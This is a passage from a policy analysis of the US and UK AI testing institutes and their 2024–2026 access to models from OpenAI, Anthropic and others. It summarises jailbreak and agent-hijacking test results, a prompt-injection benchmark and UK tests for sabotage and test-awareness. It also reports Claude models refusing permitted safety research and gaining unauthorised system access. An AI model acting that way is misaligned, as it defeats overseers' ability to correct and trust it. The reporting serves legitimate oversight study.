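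In April the government hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that he had to leave because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article by Zhang (张) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays that report.

If the Post's anonymous sources were right, officials removed Burns as head of a testing body because of the government's quarrel with his former employer. The speed of his removal fits a political decision better than a judgement of his work. Rival developers might reasonably have disliked showing unreleased models to someone who had recently worked for a competitor, but that was not the reported reason, and rules on conflicts of interest exist to deal with it. Other developers could conclude that a dispute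 with the White House might affect who judges their models.

Chris Fall took over as CAISI director. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had been acting head of ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research. He resigned in July after three months, and neither he nor the government gave a reason at the time. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Federal AI oversight was again without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and it still had none in November.

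Zhang counts Fall as the third senior AI official to leave that year. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had left in March. Zhang also argues that the administration was sidelining CAISI, and gives two examples.

The more telling example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a little-known export-control power to make Anthropic take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. The department lifted the ban at the end of the month, once Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan. One would expect a government to consult its AI testers on whether a model is too dangerous to sell, yet CAISI had no central role. Zhang's other example is Gold Eagle, a White House programme from July for sharing information about software vulnerabilities. Officials named Commerce and Homeland Security among the participating agencies, but not CAISI. This is weaker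 evidence, since CAISI belongs to Commerce and may have taken part without being named.

The export ban also matters for developer trust. Lutnick said in his 2025 statement that CAISI would regularly work with other Commerce offices, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. A developer that shows CAISI an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement is showing it to a department that can take the model off the market. There is no public evidence that CAISI's tests led to the ban, but a company's lawyers would want to know what stops CAISI from passing test results to the export controllers.

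After the ban ended, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Zhang notes that the proposal overlaps heavily with CAISI's original purpose. It suggests that Hassabis did not think CAISI was enough, though not necessarily that he distrusted it.

### The second renaming

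The next name came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces it to July 2025, when the president said at the launch of his AI Action Plan that he could not stand the term. In September 2026 he polled users of his social network on alternatives, and three days later he told the UN General Assembly that all United States documents would switch to "Super Intelligence".

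He made this an order on 29 September, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He signed it hours after discussing AI risks over lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Under the order, the executive branch must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, and must not "acknowledge" the old terms. The next day NIST edited its main AI page, first published in 2017 and now called *Super intelligence*. The page still listed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework under the old name.

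By 12 October, Reuters was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order of 29 September is almost certainly the reason, although the Commerce Department does not appear to have announced the institute's new name separately. The order alone does not explain the wording, because replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Somebody chose to put innovation before standards and to keep initials that begin with C, A, I and S.

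This renaming shows much less about the institute's remit than Lutnick's did, because it applied to the whole executive branch and came with no new list of tasks. Industry's reaction was friendly. Elon Musk said he would rename his own AI unit, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on a Meta earnings call. None of this suggests that developers would share more or less with the institute because of its name.

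The order's one substantive provision gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Writing technical definitions is the kind of work NIST does, but Trump gave this task to the White House. A legal definition can decide which systems a rule covers.

### Who directs the institute now

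The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, may already have had a say in running the institute. A senior Commerce official told The Information that around April 2026 Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Cairncross heads the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which is also part of the White House.

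Six months before October is April, when Burns arrived and left and Fall started. If the dates are right, Fall had two White House officials as co-managers for most or all of his three months as director. That might have made his job harder, but nobody has publicly linked it to his resignation.

Co-management goes well beyond what Lutnick announced in 2025, when his department listed the Office of Science and Technology Policy as one of several bodies CAISI would coordinate with and did not mention ONCD. It is unclear what the two men could decide. Choosing which models to test, or holding back a report, would affect the institute's independence far more than attending planning meetings.

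The Information also reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials, whom it did not name, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* gives this explanation some support. It describes how Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, had spent eight months directing the many departments that worked on AI before staff upheavals left a gap. The White House had lost its coordinator and relied on an institute without a permanent head, so it had practical reasons to bring the testers closer, whether or not closer control is good for the tests.

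That month, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to fill the gap. It would bring together federal work on AI and deal with industry and public groups, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports. He also named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as AI czar to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the American lead in AI.

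Clayton's appointment put the head of the US intelligence agencies in charge of coordinating AI policy. A year earlier, those agencies had been one of CAISI's partners. Reuters does not say that CAISSI reports to him, but developers now have to consider his two roles when deciding whether to share internal documents with the institute.

### Did the move happen?

The shift towards the White House had partly happened by early November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites two former government officials who said that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to an office of the White House. The former officials did not say whether the three officials had changed jobs or moved desks. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence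 Force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

Every account of the new arrangement comes from anonymous officials: a White House official who defended the move, a senior Commerce official who described the co-management, and two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Despite their different positions, they agree that the White House was taking a larger part in running the institute. The arrangement was described as informal, and the institute remained a unit of the Commerce Department. An informal line of command is harder for Congress or a developer to examine than a formal one.

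Current staff have not commented publicly. The two former officials asked for anonymity to protect people who still work at the institute, which suggests they feared reprisals against those staff. The Associated Press also mentions departures, without saying how many people left or why.

In August, members of Congress began to ask why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The halt came before the second renaming and the reported move, so neither can have caused it. It came after Lutnick's reported invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross and after the June executive order on classified testing. Either might be connected with the halt, as might the loss of two directors, but no official has publicly explained it.

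By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which it probably would not have done if it distrusted the institute. But OpenAI also benefits from being able to point to a federal tester, particularly one that cannot block a release, so its support is weak evidence about the institute's independence.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on everything from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit research group, wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more funding. It would benefit from both, since it has $10 million a year and an acting head. But the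 money would come with the risk the critics described, and a larger institute would do little for the public if its findings stayed private.

### What NIST's standing protected

NIST's reputation as a neutral measurement body offered some protection. The institute stayed inside the agency through both renamings, and developers continued to sign voluntary agreements with it. When Fall left, the head of NIST, not a White House aide, temporarily took over. NIST also continued its own measurement work. In the week after Fall resigned, it launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

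It offered much less protection against the people above NIST. The Commerce Secretary could give the institute a commercial aim and invite White House officials to help run it. The administration could remove a director within days, and the president could rename the subject of the institute's work, with NIST updating its website the next day. The institute has no permanent basis in statute, so Congress had not set its tasks or its director's term, and none of these changes needed a vote.

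The halt in publication does the most damage, because NIST earned its reputation by publishing methods and results that other people could check. The Associated Press compares the institute with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. But CAISSI has never been able to impose standards on developers, and it no longer publishes its results. No one has produced evidence that the White House changed a finding, but without new reports, people outside the government would have trouble noticing if it did.

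## What OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes before and after the renamings

OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving both institutes early access to new models after the 2025 renamings, and the access became deeper. In late 2024 the institutes had limited time with a model that was close to release. By summer 2025 they also had models with reduced safeguards and inside information about how the safeguards worked. The UK institute also continued to cover subjects beyond weapons and hacking. But the public learned less about some of the results. The institutes published full reports on their joint 2024 tests, whereas Anthropic's first two system cards of 2025 included none of the institutes' findings.

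### The joint tests of late 2024

The UK institute tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared its results with the US institute. In a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Stein-Perlman (2024) inferred that this access was as shallow as possible. He reasoned that Anthropic would have advertised deeper access, and noted that it described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. His first point is an argument from silence, but the institutes' reports from later that year are consistent with it.

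In October 2024 both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists the test subjects as biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests and shared their findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October. They published the findings on 19 November, but the UK institute withheld its biology results.

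For many of the tests, the institutes set the model up as an agent that could run commands in a closed computer environment. Staff first tried it on practice tasks to correct faults in their set-up that made the model look weaker than it was. The US institute then gave it 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 32.5% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%. In biology, it did worse than human experts on most types of multiple-choice research question, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

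The safeguards did badly when both institutes tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In their full report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the institutes describe an attack that the UK team had developed against the older version of the model and that worked unchanged on the new one. The model complied with 78% of one set of harmful requests at the first attempt and with 98% within five attempts. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and noted that earlier research had found the same of other companies' models.

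The UK institute had written a set of 115 requests for help with crime in consultation with the Home Office, and used the ones about self-harm and violence, fraud, and illegal sales. The two were therefore already working together on such tests when Kyle announced a criminal misuse team with the Home Office in February 2025.

The institutes' account of the safeguard tests does not mention a reduced-safeguard model. To check whether a jailbreak had made the model less capable, the UK team retested it on harmless science questions, which the team acknowledged were only a stand-in. Anthropic later said that reduced-safeguard models allowed more precise scoring of harmful answers. Together, these details suggest that the UK team probably did not have such a model for the safeguard tests in October 2024.

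The institutes next tested OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. This time they did not test safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. That version also had trouble using software tools, so the testers adapted their set-up and warned that a better version might score higher. o1 solved 45% of the US institute's hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that none of the comparison models had solved. On the other tests, it mostly performed about as well as those models.

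National security agencies took part in these tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with helping on cyber, and experts from the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health with helping on biology. The cyber experts read transcripts of o1 at work, so the NSA had access to output from an unreleased OpenAI model six months before Lutnick renamed the institute.

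The public learned the results from the institutes. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the tests but leaves out the findings. Publication also let outsiders check the institutes' work. For example, NIST's summary gives o1 a score of 36% on one group of UK hacking tasks, while the full report gives 46%.

### The record by release

The table lists those two tests alongside later releases. "Weapons" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "autonomy" means a model's ability to do long tasks, especially AI research, without human help.

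| Release | Institutes and timing | Time allowed | Access described | Subjects | Findings in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Both, before release | "Limited period" | Early access | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Institutes' own report, without UK biology |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Both, before release | "Limited period" | Early access, without all the final safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development | Institutes' own report, without UK biology |
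| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Both, before release | Not stated | Early access, internal report on abilities | Weapons, cyber, autonomy | None in the system card |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Both, before release | Not stated | Early access, internal report promised | Weapons, cyber, autonomy | None in the system card |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | UK from May; US before and after release | Ongoing | UK: reduced-safeguard models, details of safeguards. US: early access | UK: biological safeguards. US: product security | OpenAI's account |
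| GPT-5, August 2025 | UK, before release | Ongoing from May | Reduced-safeguard models, details of safeguards | Biological safeguards | OpenAI's account |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | No new test of the model; both tested its filters | Not stated | Details of safeguards | Safeguards | Anthropic's account |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK, before release | Not stated | Early access | Misalignment | Some figures in the Opus 4.5 system card |
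| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Both, before release | UK: 8 days on sabotage. US: one week on biology | Early access, internal report promised | Weapons, cyber, safeguards, misalignment | UK findings on sabotage, quoted by Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, September and October 2026 | No test mentioned in Anthropic's summaries | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None in the summaries |

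Most releases from 2026 are missing from the table, as are OpenAI's after GPT-5, so it cannot settle whether access stayed this deep.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month as the UK renaming. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* uses the UK institute's new name and the US institute's old one. Anthropic had given both institutes its capabilities report, an internal assessment of the model's dangerous abilities, and asked for feedback. It also used their analysis in deciding how much protection the model needed. Much of this work must have come before or very soon after Kyle's speech, so the renaming is unlikely to explain it. In May, Anthropic promised the institutes a "minimally redacted" copy of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.

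Three months later, Anthropic did not repeat the government tests for Opus 4.1. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the model was only a small improvement on Opus 4 and that the earlier tests were still relevant. Anthropic also dropped its own expert red-teaming and trials with human participants for that release, so it does not seem to have been trying to avoid the institutes. Still, the decision shows that under a voluntary agreement the company decides which models are new enough to test. Anthropic later wrote that the institutes had evaluated its filters on models including Opus 4.1 before deployment. Both statements can be true if the institutes tested the filters and not the model's abilities, but Anthropic did not say so.

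The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 is the only one in the table with exact testing times. Anthropic reported that the UK institute started its sabotage tests on 13 November 2025 and had eight days. CAISI had one week for biology, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. Either window was long enough for a light automated round at most, according to the UK institute's 2024 estimates. The institutes had deeper access than before, but they did not always have enough time to test a release thoroughly.

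Anthropic (2026) publishes short summaries alongside the full system cards for its autumn 2026 models. The summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 do not mention a test by either institute. At the time, the UK institute was not receiving new American models, including Mythos 5.1. The omission is only weak evidence that no test took place, because the summaries leave out much detail. Anthropic did test Haiku 5.5 on a benchmark that both institutes had built with Gray Swan, an AI security company. The benchmark measures how often instructions hidden in a web page or email can hijack an AI agent. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, down from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. A company can run a benchmark like this by itself, so the institutes can improve its testing without having access to the model.

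### The September 2025 accounts

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two renamed institutes. Both accounts were much more specific about access than the system cards had been.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the UK institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May. The testing continued through the releases of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the testers models with reduced safeguards, unreleased safeguard prototypes, its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and access to the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also switched off some protections so that they could examine parts of the system separately, and stopped its enforcement system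 from banning their accounts.

This was close to what the UK institute had asked for in 2024, although OpenAI does not mention letting the institute fine-tune models or giving anyone the weights.

The two teams met about once a week. The institute looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described product configurations that let harmful material through without alerting the moderation system. Others led OpenAI to retrain its filters or change how it enforced its rules. OpenAI did not say how long these fixes took.

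The testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. According to OpenAI, the UK institute thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. The institute had found some of the earlier failures using information and tools that criminals would not have, so the number of reports does not measure how exposed the public product was.

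CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released version, where it found two previously unknown security flaws. In certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, then combined weaknesses into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it, which is the only repair time in either company's account.

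Anthropic gave both institutes the same kinds of deep access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a range of models supplied for testing, from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then see how well it still worked against each added defence. They also received the design of the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and the specific requests that Anthropic prohibits. As they worked, they could see the filters' scores for their attempts. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases.

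Government testers found several universal jailbreaks and kinds of disguised harmful material that Anthropic's filters missed. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. In one case it decided a patch was not enough and restructured its safeguards to deal with a whole class of attacks. When it published its account, it was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its defences. It did not date the repairs, so their speed cannot be compared with OpenAI's.

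Both companies had an interest in choosing examples that made them look open and quick to respond, and neither mentioned refusing a request for access. But UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both gave the institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details."

The US government presented the same work as help for American industry. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) tied it to an instruction from President Trump to protect the private sector from AI security risks. NIST added that CAISI had been assisting developers in this area for a year. For about nine months of that year, it was still called the AI Safety Institute.

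### Why access became deeper

The timing is consistent with the renamings having had some influence. The UK institute started its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards three months after Kyle's speech, and the joint reports of 2024 show no sign of comparable access. Both companies also praised the governments' national security expertise. Anthropic singled out cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how).

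But neither company cited the new names or remits as its reason for sharing more. The government expertise they praised was also available earlier, as the NSA's part in the o1 tests shows. Anthropic said its work with the institutes began with consultations and grew over the past year into regular access at several stages of development, which might have happened without the renamings.

A change in the models is at least as good an explanation. In February 2025 Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger protections, and said it was speeding up work on filters and monitoring. It then released Opus 4 under its stricter safety standard as a precaution. OpenAI was investing heavily in biological safeguards over the same period. Both companies therefore had new defences to test and a reason to show testers how they were built.

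The difference in what the two institutes received also does not fit the renaming explanation very well. OpenAI says it gave the UK institute the reduced-safeguard models and details of the safeguards, and gave CAISI early access to a product. If a promise to help American companies had persuaded OpenAI to share, CAISI would probably have received at least as much as the UK institute. It is more likely that they received different things because they were doing different jobs.

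### Did the subjects narrow?

Neither joint test in 2024 measured bias, so Kyle's decision to drop the subject did not narrow this kind of testing, in which biology and cyber were already central. Anthropic's system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 add chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and list autonomy where the institutes had listed software and AI development.

By November 2025 the institutes were testing more areas. Their tests of Claude Opus 4.5 covered weapons, cyber, safeguards and misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic gave the UK institute an early version for open-ended misalignment testing "at their discretion", as it had done with Sonnet 4.5. The institute chose to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it inside the company.

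The testers built realistic coding tasks and watched for sabotage. They found none from Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, though both models often refused to help with safety research that they called inappropriate or concerning, including work on reducing a model's autonomy. The institute also checked whether the models could detect that they were being tested, since a model that detects a test might behave better than usual. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With written reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. But when the testers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use.

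The UK institute called this initial evidence against a risk of sabotage and pointed out that it had tried only a limited set of scenarios. Anthropic got similar results from its own tests on the same version and did not see significant changes in sabotage-related behaviour in the model it released. These results are strong evidence that the security remit did not confine the UK institute to weapons and crime. Anthropic published them with the institute's caveats.

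The evidence of narrowing is stronger for the US institute. The only CAISI test that Anthropic describes separately in the Opus 4.5 card examined whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory procedures and new ideas for biological threats. OpenAI said CAISI's tests of its models covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities and other matters relevant to national security. In 2024 the US institute had also tested how well models could improve other AI systems. It may have continued, because Anthropic gives a single list of subjects for both institutes and does not say which institute tested what.

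Safeguard testing may have narrowed in Britain too. In 2024 the UK institute checked whether Claude would help with self-harm, fraud and illegal sales. Neither company mentions those subjects in its September 2025 account, and OpenAI's describes the UK institute testing only for biological misuse. The institute could still have tested the other subjects on public products, without special access.

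### What METR received

Comparing the institutes with METR, a non-profit evaluator, partly tests whether these changes were specific to government. In 2024 Anthropic treated METR much as it treated the institutes. METR did an initial exploration of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's autonomy before its release, and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that METR independently assessed the upgraded model. In February 2025 METR received the same capabilities report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the two institutes.

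A gap then seems to have opened between what government and non-government testers received. Anthropic named only the two government institutes as testers and as recipients of the capabilities report in the third-party assessment sections of the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 system cards. Its September 2025 account of deep access to safeguards is also about government testers. OpenAI had earlier been much more guarded with METR than it later was with the UK institute.

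This suggests that the institutes gained something that METR did not, but it does not show whether their new names made the difference. METR specialises in autonomy, so it had less use for the details of a biological filter. As government bodies, the institutes can also bring in experts who know state secrets about weapons, but both could do that before 2025. OpenAI also worked with non-government partners on its biological safeguards, in a programme of more than 5,000 hours of testing.

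METR also remained involved. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists it beside the two institutes as an outside evaluator. The UK institute relied partly on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, and Anthropic ran one of METR's tasks on Opus 4. In 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. Such a review would normally require internal records, but Anthropic did not specify in the announcement which ones METR would get.

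### What the system cards leave out

Developers write their own system cards, and none of the cards in the table lists what an institute requested but did not receive. If CAISI had requested three weeks with Opus 4.5 and received one, the card would look the same as if it had requested only one week. Similarly, when a company does not mention supplying a reduced-safeguard model, it may have refused to supply one, the institute may not have asked, or the company may have supplied one without saying so.

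Cards also don't reliably show how many tests took place. OpenAI's card for o1 reported that the institutes had tested the model but not what they had found. The September 2025 accounts revealed months of work that had continued between releases, which a document about a single model can easily omit.

The reasons a company reports no government test results are sometimes public. Anthropic explained why it skipped the government tests of Opus 4.1. Since February 2024 it has also worked on nuclear and radiological risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, and it does not publish the results. This secrecy predates both renamings. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level scores and guidance, so the company could not publish the details.

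More often there is no explanation for the missing results. In 2024 the UK institute said only that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time". Anthropic described CAISI's biology test of Opus 4.5 in two sentences and gave no result. CAISI may have considered the findings too dangerous to release, or Anthropic may have preferred to leave them out.

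## May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements

In 2024 the US institute announced testing agreements with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST revealed more about access than it had in 2024, but did not say how long CAISI could keep a model or what else the government could do with the results. Alarm over AI hacking and the prospect of compulsory tests explain the timing better than the institute's security remit does. Google is a partial exception, because it had moved closer to the UK institute months earlier.

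### The published terms

The official terms come from one short announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before public release and assess them again afterwards. The later assessment lets it check the version customers get, which may differ from the one it tested first.

Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. This suggests that such access had become routine in the US as well as in Britain, though NIST's statement does not commit the three new signatories to providing it.

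The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", where specialists can use secret knowledge, for example about weapons, without exposing it. A developer may therefore learn that its model did badly but not why, as already happens in Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration. It is unclear who would run the classified tests. The institute's remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still gives it the lead only on "unclassified evaluations".

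Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. They also give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute has led since November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its other founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
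- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- the Homeland Security department and its cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- the National Institutes of Health, part of the health department

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

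*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS as the body that will evaluate the models, but NIST said only that other agencies' evaluators "may participate". Developers would want to know which is right, because NSA staff might work directly with their unreleased models in the first case but see only CAISI's results in the second. The question of NSA access predates the new remit, since NSA experts read transcripts of OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

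### The unpublished terms

NIST did not publish the agreements. Its announcement gave no duration, no minimum testing time before a launch and no rule on how long CAISI may keep a model or its outputs. It also did not state any limits on how agencies may use what they learn, or say who may publish results. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* points out that the administration did not disclose what controls it might impose on a model after a bad result.

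Limits on how test results can be used probably matter most for developer trust, because CAISI's work involves both government purchasing and regulation. NIST lists a memorandum under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI that federal agencies might buy. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, regulators are also meant to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Neither fact shows that CAISI passes results from voluntary tests to purchasing agencies or regulators. The agreements may forbid it, as NIST's written terms for its ARIA programme forbid using those tests for oversight, but outsiders cannot check.

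The British government was more open about its own deal with Google. It published the full text of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months and is not legally binding. Taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for government contracts. The text is as vague about testing as NIST's announcement. Google promises the UK institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, without specifying how early the institute will get access or with which safeguards.

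By Monday 11 May, the link to NIST's announcement led to an error message, and it later redirected to CAISI's own website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. The deletion removed the official description of the terms, at least for a time, but did not in itself cancel the agreements.

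### The renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

NIST also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST has not published the old or new memoranda, so outsiders can compare only its announcements of them.

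| | Announcement of August 2024 | Announcement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to test | Safety risks | National security risks |
| Aims | Research on testing models and reducing risks | Testing, AI security, voluntary product improvements, understanding international competition |
| Timing | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Reduced-safeguard models | No mention | "Frequently" supplied |
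| Classified testing | No mention | Allowed |
| Other US agencies | No mention | May take part in tests |
| UK institute | Joint feedback to developers | No mention |

Some of these differences may exist only in the announcements. Anthropic was supplying unprotected models by September 2025, and NIST has not said whether it had renegotiated the memorandum by then. The US and UK institutes were also still working together, despite the silence about the UK institute. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes their joint test of a Chinese model's hacking abilities in July 2026.

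The stated purpose changed from safety to national security and competition. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the change and stayed. It is not known whether the government asked them for more access in return, or whether they got better protection for what they share.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. The institute had published reports on at least five. Two were joint reports with the UK institute in 2024, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The other three covered Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, evaluated a group of DeepSeek models, and the later two were NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

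That is about one evaluation in eight, and the true share may be lower. CAISI can test downloadable Chinese models without an agreement, and NIST gave the figure of 40 evaluations right after describing tests under its agreements with developers, so the figure may cover only tests under agreements. If it does, the institute had published full reports on only two of the 40, both before the 2025 renaming.

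However, NIST did not define "evaluation" and may have counted several rounds of testing on one model separately, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Some of the missing tests, such as those of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, also appear in developers' system cards, though usually without CAISI's findings.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model, or whether the developer fixed it. They have to take the "voluntary product improvements" largely on trust, apart from the few repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic have described. In a June 2026 letter to the White House, US senator Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek's security flaws lets businesses avoid unsafe products. CAISI has published no comparable recent reports to help businesses choose between American models.

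Budd was responding to news that White House officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this news from The Wall Street Journal. The pause came a month after NIST gave the figure of 40, so it cannot explain the gap. It was also incomplete, since NIST's news list includes later items on three more Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

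Secrecy benefits developers because CAISI has handled unreleased models from competing companies, and a company is more likely to hand over a model with its safeguards removed if the results will stay private. But secrecy also leaves a developer with no official report to show customers if its model does well, and no easy way to check whether CAISI judged a rival by the same standard if it does badly.

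### Google's record with the two institutes

Google DeepMind says it has worked with the UK institute since the institute opened in November 2023 (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). It gave the institute early generations of its Gemini models to test. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. When journalists asked whether either institute had tested the model, the company responded without answering the question, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

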